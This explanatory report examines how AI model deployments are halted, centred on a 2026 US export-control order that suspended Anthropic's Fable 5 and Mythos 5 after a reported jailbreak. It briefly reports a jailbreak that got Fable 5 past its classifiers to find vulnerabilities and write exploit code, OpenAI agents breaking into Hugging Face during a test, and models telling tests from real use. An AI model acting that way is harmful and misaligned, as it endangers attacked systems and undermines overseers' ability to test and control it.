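# Rules for halting the deployment of an AI model after a safety violation

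## What it means to halt a deployed model

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for every customer. The government lifted the order 18 days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that governments have no agreed standard for when a newly found weakness in a model's defences calls for action.

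Halting a model's deployment means stopping or narrowing its use. Deployment here means making a model available to anyone, whether the public, selected customers, or the developer's own staff. A halt can range from blocking one group of users to removing the model permanently. How much it can achieve depends first on who holds a working copy of the model, and only then on the law.

### How a model reaches its users

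In practice, a model is a large file of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs it. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can use the model, and everyone else has to go through someone who has the file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with expert nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations, describes a scale of access that runs from models no outsider can use to weights anyone may download.

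Many of the best-known commercial models are hosted, meaning the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls. People reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send it requests. Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can refuse it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded one such cutoff on the evening of 12 June, using a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute. The model returned a greeting at 9:57 pm Eastern time, but at 9:59 pm the script received only an error message recommending another Anthropic model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company received the order at 5:21 pm, so Willison kept access for more than four and a half hours afterward, although the cutoff itself took about a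 minute.

Business customers often get a model through a cloud company that runs its own copy. AWS's *Data protection*, a documentation page for Amazon's model-hosting service Bedrock, explains that Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and the developer cannot access. A developer that wants to stop such a copy has to ask the cloud company to do it. Anthropic did so on 12 June. An Amazon notice of 9:26 pm Eastern time, reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), told customers that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. Restoring access also depends on the cloud companies. When the order ended, Anthropic could give a date for the return of its own products, but for Amazon, Google and Microsoft it promised only to move as quickly as possible.

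Halting a model is harder once its weights have been published. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded the file and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where programmers share code and models, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft could remove only its own page. Bengio and colleagues write that nobody can roll back every copy of any such "open-weight" model, although hosting sites can deter casual users by taking copies down. Users can also strip out the refusal training, filters and other safeguards that prevent dangerous use, and a later repair reaches only those who install it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)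 therefore emphasizes testing for worst-case misuse before release.

A hosted model would be in the same position if someone stole it, because the thief would have the file. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

The remaining route is internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) defines as a developer making a model available for use within the company. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave an example in July 2026. It had given staff limited use of a model built for long tasks, and it paused their access because they saw kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

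Switching off an internal model is technically easy, but outsiders may never learn there was a reason to. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that public scrutiny pushes companies to fix visible problems in released products, and that no similar pressure exists inside the company, where staff may be using the strongest models to build the next ones. The law is also unsettled, because rules often exempt research and the line between research and internal use is blurry enough for a working system to escape them. The June order did apply inside the company, since it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

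### Three things people call a safety violation

Developers may need to halt a model after release even if they tested it beforehand. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early study of the problem, gives two reasons. First, tests miss problems, partly because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to try them all, and partly because some dangers appear only when the model meets other systems or determined attackers. Second, a model can become more capable after release, when users find better ways to prompt it, connect it to other tools, or wrap it in software that lets it work through many steps alone. Bengio and colleagues have since reported that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

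When something does go wrong, "safety violation" may refer to any of three quite different situations.

A developer may have broken a duty. California and New York law require developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and a report on each model's capabilities and risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A company that releases a model without the report is in breach even if the model is harmless. WizardLM 2 was a similar case, although the duty came from Microsoft's own rules. The researchers had skipped a test, and nobody needed to show that the model had hurt anyone. Breaches are usually the easiest of the three to prove, because it is simple to check whether a document exists.

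A safety violation may be an incident, meaning actual harm or a system that got out of its developer's control. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face during a security test. The break-in itself is clear, but people disagree about the cause, and the fault could lie with the model, its safeguards, the design of the test or the people running it. The agents were being evaluated at the time, so an incident can happen before any public release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes OpenAI's response, which included a two-week stop to part of the training of its latest models. Such a stop delays deployment but does not halt a model already in use.

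Somebody may also halt a model because they have concluded that it is too dangerous, even though it has caused no harm so far. The June order, for example, followed a report by Amazon researchers of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Sources told Axios that the report showed access to abilities that threatened national security (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic replied that no jailbreak disclosed to it had led to a harmful result, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. The two sides disagree about what might happen, so neither can settle the dispute by pointing to damage or to a missing document.

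For a halting procedure, the workable definition of a safety violation covers both breaches of a stated duty and findings that a model, as deployed, poses a risk above a stated limit. An incident is best treated as evidence, which may prove a breach, show that the risk exceeds the limit, or do neither.

### Kinds of halt, and who can impose them

| Kind of halt | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
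| Restriction | Leaves the model in use but limits its functions, users or places | A cap on prompts per hour |
| Pause | Stops use until a set date, or until the developer meets stated conditions | A suspension that lasts until an outside reviewer approves the repaired model |
| Prohibition | Forbids release, or keeps the model off the market with no fixed end | An order not to launch a model that has failed a required safety test |
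| Withdrawal | Takes a model already in use out of service | Microsoft's removal of its chatbot Tay after 16 hours |

These categories overlap. A withdrawal takes a model out of service but leaves open whether it returns. It is also a pause if the order sets conditions for a return, and amounts to a prohibition if the order sets none. A measure can also have a broader effect than its wording suggests. The June order was on paper a restriction on one class of users, and it became a withdrawal only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Whether a narrow measure is available therefore depends on what the developer has already built. O'Brien and colleagues list restrictions by user, frequency of use, capability and purpose, and several of these require the developer to know who its customers are.

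A developer can impose any of the four on a model it hosts whenever it chooses, if its contracts allow it. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to write that permission into their customer agreements, but they are more concerned that developers may be reluctant to use it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay within a day, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica within three, before other businesses depended on either. A company whose customers have built products on its model could lose those customers to a rival that kept its own model running, and in some industries a sudden shutdown could itself endanger people.

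A government agency can order a halt only if the law authorizes it. Anthropic argues that the US government needs more power to block dangerous deployments than current law provides, and has asked for a statute that would grant it. Anthropic would be subject to that statute and has a clear interest in its wording. Without such a statute, officials can use a law with a different main purpose, as they did in June with export controls, or ask a company to act voluntarily.

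A court can act only after someone brings a legal claim. It can then issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, which may be temporary or permanent and may cover one feature or the whole model. A court can also suspend or strike down an agency's order, so it may either halt a model or allow it back into use. An order to halt a model works only if it reaches someone who can switch the model off, and no one can do that once the weights have been published.

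### Five questions for any procedure

No matter who imposes the halt, the procedure must specify what triggers it, who must prove what, which measure is taken, who gets a hearing, and how the halt ends.

One company's internal rule shows how the first few fit together. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the rule, which OpenAI adopted for its training runs and evaluations after the Hugging Face break-in. Monitoring software must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, they must pause the run at once. The trigger is the alert, and the measure is a pause. The burden of proof falls on those who want to continue, because uncertainty is enough to stop the work. With the same software and time limit, a rule that required staff to prove a real danger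 before pausing would stop far fewer runs.

The other two questions become pressing when the order to halt comes from outside the company. The developer will want to see the evidence and respond to it. Its customers may have as much at stake as it does. Both sides may trust only an independent evaluator, meaning a qualified outside body with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic said that the letter it received in June gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

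Anthropic and the government described the end of the halt differently. Anthropic stressed a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Another developer in the same position could not tell from these accounts what it would have to do to resume deployment.

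A procedure is rules-based when lawmakers or regulators have fixed its triggers, evidence, measures, deadlines and appeals in advance and apply them to every developer alike. An ad hoc intervention is an order or request that a government makes for one case, without having published standards beforehand. An ad hoc order can still be lawful. Anthropic called the June order a "legal directive" and obeyed it. Such an order could also be mild, and the government could be entirely right about the danger, while a fixed rule could take a model offline within the hour. A procedure can also be partly rules-based. OpenAI set its half-hour rule in advance, but the rule binds only OpenAI, and the company can rewrite it.

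Fixing the rules in advance is difficult. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) examine SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in September 2024 that would have covered models trained with more than a set amount of computation. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, would almost certainly have fallen below that threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose covering companies instead, for example based on their yearly spending on AI research. Anthropic's proposal combines both, with a computation threshold for the model and a revenue or spending threshold for the company.

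These thresholds all determine which developers the rules cover, but not what a covered developer's model must do, or be capable of doing, before someone may halt it. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan thought the dangerous properties of models were still too unclear and too disputed to write directly into a legal trigger.

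## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic his order on 12 June 2026, no US statute defined when an AI model was too dangerous to leave in use. He relied on export control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreign adversaries, and applied it to a product Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. The government and Anthropic have given different accounts of how serious the flaw was and whether the company refused to fix it.

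### Before the order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. The first Mythos model, released by Anthropic in April, could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks on its own. Anthropic therefore gave it only to selected organisations, for defensive use, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the list grew from 12 US companies to about 50, and that the government then approved another 111 organisations, many of them abroad.

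Anthropic later told officials that it had added roughly 50 more. According to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan, one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports conflicting accounts: the White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over the company's access, while a source close to Anthropic says it revoked the access without any such threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, which would mean that part of the government wanted them before anyone had reported a jailbreak.

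Anthropic released both models on 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5's main protection against misuse for hacking was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, creating what it calls a safety margin, so that a user who got just past the filter would usually still be far from anything dangerous. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. A source close to the company made a weaker claim to Axios, that Anthropic had told the government about the planned date several times and the government had not objected.

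### 11 and 12 June

The warning came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 had found a way to prompt it past its safeguards, so that it pointed out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the weakness. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a scheduled call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

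The discovery may not have been entirely accidental. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

The government says officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a call at 1 pm Eastern time that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further detail. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on a series of calls that the bypass was narrow. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, summarising Politico, lists Bessent, Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross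 among the officials involved, and says they believed Amazon's findings were sufficient proof.

Lutnick's letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, required the company to obtain a licence "until further notice" before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Reporters who saw copies described his reasons differently. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The two accounts are compatible, since Lutnick named who he was worried about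 but did not give the facts behind his concern.

Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, and by about 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the flaw?

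David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House and is its former AI "czar", gave the administration's fullest public account in a post on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration then reluctantly issued the order. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's first position was that the issue was not real and that it would do nothing.

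A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. In its public statement that night, Anthropic did not mention any offer to fix it. The company argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases.

Both sides could be partly right. Anthropic announced its repair 18 days later, after training a new filter and having the government test it. If officials really gave Anthropic 90 minutes, it could have met the demand only by withdrawing the model, and it may have refused to do that while remaining willing to work on a repair. That does not fully answer the administration's complaint, because Anthropic could have suspended Fable 5 voluntarily while it investigated. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause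 would have prevented the order.

Officials may also have had reasons they did not give the company. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, quotes a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group the White House meant or how it learned of this. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the order.

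Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models (S&P Global, 2026).

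Some observers suspected that the June order came from a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's label. A federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), while a divided appeals panel in Washington found that the Pentagon's security concerns justified excluding Anthropic's models (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither ruling was about the June order, so they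 don't settle why the government issued it.

### What Anthropic's comparison tests show

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak had yielded nothing special. It gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report, and many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. These models included its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could also write the one piece of exploit code, even Haiku 4.5, which is small and cheap. Anthropic first mentioned this code in its longer account of 30 June. Its 12 June statement described only a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws.

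Several outsiders agreed that the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions people defending software ask every day. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking for an end to the restrictions.

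The tests, if accurate, are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing that was not already available elsewhere, including from a Chinese model that the order did not cover. They cannot show how much more someone else might have got out of Fable 5 with the same technique. Anthropic itself says that the underlying model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It also says that the technique exposed none of those unique abilities and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour.

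Anthropic and the government were also comparing different things. Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had produced with what other models could produce. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos, which compares the models without their safeguards. By this reasoning, even a small flaw in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than a large one in a weaker model's. Anthropic would reply that the jailbreak reached only into the safety margin. Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims by running the other models, but the government had given them nothing comparable to check. According to The Next Web, it had still not explained its concern publicly by 24 June.

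### How export law reached the two models

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and technical knowledge that also have military uses. BIS exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally it publishes a list of controlled items, and a company checks whether its product is listed and whether it needs a licence to sell to a given country.

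Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had faced no such restriction. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had added a category for the weights of advanced models in January 2025. But the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule, and has not enforced it.

Lutnick used a faster route, the "is informed" letter. BIS sends such a letter privately to a single company to tell it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment period that usually precedes a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent these letters fairly often to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment. Those letters covered sales to specific Chinese customers, and broader public rules often followed. The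 State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. Kessler confirmed to the House committee that the June order had not gone through interagency review and said that it did not need to.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter.

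The first is 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), a regulation that allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, or serve their purposes. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give this worry some factual basis. The order's breadth is harder to justify, because the regulation deals with listed countries and Lutnick required a licence for foreign persons from every country. The firm found no precedent for this.

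The other ground is a statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which authorises interim controls on "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security. It fits a worldwide order better because it contains no list of hostile countries. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

An order about exports can affect people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule in 15 C.F.R. 734.13(b). Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in California who shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague may need the same licence as for sending the design to India. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, but many people on work visas do, including some Anthropic employees.

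### Is using a hosted model an export?

The whole chain depends on Anthropic exporting something when a foreign customer types a question into Fable 5. The weights stay on servers in the United States, and the customer receives only an answer. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

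Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal authority for the order "plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the most favourable early reading among legal scholars. He wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to infer which powers Commerce was probably using. He distinguished three things the government might be controlling: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

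Export law fits a model's weights best, because the weights are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so an export control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. As Rozenshtein points out, it could deny access to some of the researchers needed to repair the flaw.

The government has a stronger case for controlling the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that helps someone build such a tool might therefore count as controlled technology, and Anthropic does release the model's answers to users. But most people don't ask Fable 5 for that kind of help. Rozenshtein concludes that the government could defend a ban on all foreign access only as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters were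 too weak to block the dangerous answers. That argument depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

Rozenshtein himself doubts that export controls cover access to the running model. They have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to remote access. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks the power today, but this is not conclusive because legislators also pass bills to remove doubt. The bureau's own past position is stronger evidence. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code.

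*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay written after the letter became public, is more sceptical. Its argument depends on the meaning of "release". BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to a technology, because neither reveals how the technology works. Someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code. If using the model is not a release, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreign nationals inside the United States.

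The essay also responds to the argument about outputs. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name, without mentioning particular answers or saying which controlled items those answers might help to build. An answer the model has not yet given is at most potential access, which BIS says is not a release.

Commerce could reply that access does give away some of the technology, through a process called distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has itself repeatedly warned that foreign developers such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities in this way. The essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which it can run. The deemed export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a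 skilled engineer can, with effort, work back from object code to source code. The essay argues that there is likewise little reason to treat a chat with a model as a release merely because someone could distil the answers.

Anthropic might also have been exempt. The regulations don't cover software that is already widely available, partly to protect free speech. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that courts have treated published code as protected speech and that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground".

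Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay disagree less than the word "plausible" suggests. He meant that existing law could at least be read to cover the case, whereas he considered the Pentagon's label dubious. Both accept that export law can cover weights, and both doubt that it covers remote use. They differ mainly over whether it covers the model's answers, and the published letter counts against the theory that it does, because Lutnick did not rely on it. In practice, he ordered an end to all foreign access, which is the part of the export-law theory with the least support in earlier law.

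### The customer who sued

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, took the question to court. Its software, built on Anthropic's models, helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, so the order would have affected Legion even if Anthropic had kept the models available to Americans.

Legion sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June, in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export control statute, and that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from a separate law on economic sanctions. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction against enforcement. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying that a company cannot win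 back ground it loses during a suspension. Anthropic was not a party. When reporters asked for comment, it pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working with it towards a quick resolution.

The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a 31 July notice from the firm that represented Legion, records the dismissal. The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether Commerce may treat the use of a hosted model as an export.

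### Access returns in stages

Talks had begun at once. Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the two sides were at an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department that the action raised "important questions for the broader U.S. AI ecosystem" (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

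The US first eased the order on 26 June, for Mythos 5 only. Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use the model. He did not mention Fable 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 US companies and government agencies were on the approved list.

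Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because it went to organisations that officials could examine one at a time, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce had assessed the "diversion risks", meaning the chance of the model reaching the wrong hands. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the approved organisations and of Anthropic. Anthropic could not check people's nationality, but it could check where they worked, and access now depended on that instead.

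Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The 99% figure covers only that technique and does not measure how well Fable 5 resists jailbreaks in general. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

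The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. CyberScoop expected the change to make Fable 5 harder to use for defending software, which Moussouris had said such models are needed for.

Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary, and Anthropic had good reason to pass on a favourable opinion. If the summary is accurate, it raises a question about the order, because CAISI is the office that Kessler named when House members asked who assesses the risks of models, and it apparently thought well of the safeguards in place on 12 June. CAISI could still have considered them strong overall and thought the one gap was worth closing.

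### The terms of return

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick tied the lifting of the order to three commitments by Anthropic, according to DW, which drew on a copy seen by Reuters. Anthropic published a longer list the same day. It said the list combined existing work with new proposals, so not everything on it was a concession. The table compares each item with the flaw that Amazon reported.

| Step or commitment | Where it appears | Relation to the reported flaw |
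|---|---|---|
| Block the technique in Amazon's report with a new classifier | Anthropic's post | Repairs it |
| Look for security risks and address them | Lutnick's letter | Covers this flaw and any later ones |
| Monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock, and invite outside researchers to submit them | Anthropic's post | Aims to catch similar flaws sooner |
| Tell the government about significant jailbreaks, and share new safeguards for testing | Anthropic's post | Concerns similar flaws |
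| Draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others | Anthropic's post | Concerns how developers judge similar flaws |
| Report malicious activity to the government | Lutnick's letter | Goes beyond it, to what users do |
| Work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future models | Lutnick's letter | Goes beyond it |
| Give the government early access to test major new models and their safeguards | Anthropic's post | Goes beyond it |
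| Share reports on threats before publishing them, and join a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Anthropic's post | Goes beyond it |
| Provide staff and computing power for joint research | Anthropic's post | Goes beyond it |
| Work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry | Anthropic's post | Goes beyond it |

Only the new classifier addresses the specific problem that led to the order. Four other items address jailbreaks or security risks more broadly, and the remaining six concern Anthropic's general relationship with the government, including its handling of future models. Lutnick's letter of 26 June had already recorded a commitment to work on protocols, standards and releases, but only for the models under the order. The letter of 30 June extended that commitment to future models.

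It is unclear which of these items Anthropic must keep to. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic fails to "adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that the specific terms are undisclosed, and that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. Two of Legion's lawyers at the firm drafted that analysis, so they had already taken a side, but the wording they quote does leave the decision to Commerce. For example, the published terms don't specify whether Anthropic would be in breach if it gave the government less computing power than the government expected.

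Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a "fragile truce". Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Although no licence requirement remained, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on when the rest of its Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad, would regain access.

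## US approval of model releases without a statute

President Trump signed an executive order on testing new AI models ten days before Commerce Secretary Lutnick issued his order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Trump stated that his order did not authorise licensing new models. Yet on 26 June, Anthropic and OpenAI were each offering their strongest new model only to organisations that federal officials had approved. Officials had gained this power in practice, without a new statute, by making a request to one company and imposing export controls on the other.

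### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409 mainly concerns computer security. It gave three officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and to set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The officials were the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. The NSA director decides which models are covered after consulting other officials, according to *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird.

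This gave an intelligence agency a role that CAISI, a civilian body, had been taking on. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government assess early versions of their models, with CAISI leading the evaluations (GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). Under the June order, the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, is only consulted on the classified tests.

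*President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a note from another law firm, Taft, lists three ways developers can take part. They can ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive it, and help choose those partners. The partner stage is meant to give defenders a head start. An electricity company, for example, could use the model to find and repair flaws in its systems before attackers have it.

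Federal vetting under Trump's order is formally voluntary. Nothing in the order's section on testing authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, although some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump had put off signing a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead.

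### GPT-5.6

Officials were using the idea of trusted partners before they had finished the framework. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the company's next model, GPT-5.6, to go first to a short list of partners, and that it would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

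OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released three versions of GPT-5.6, the most powerful of them called Sol, to about 20 companies. It is not entirely clear how much control officials had over the list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company's participation, which matches what Altman told his staff. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government".

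Altman called the arrangement "bad news" in a public post and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. In its announcement, OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The company said it had accepted the process because it saw this as the strongest path to a wider release.

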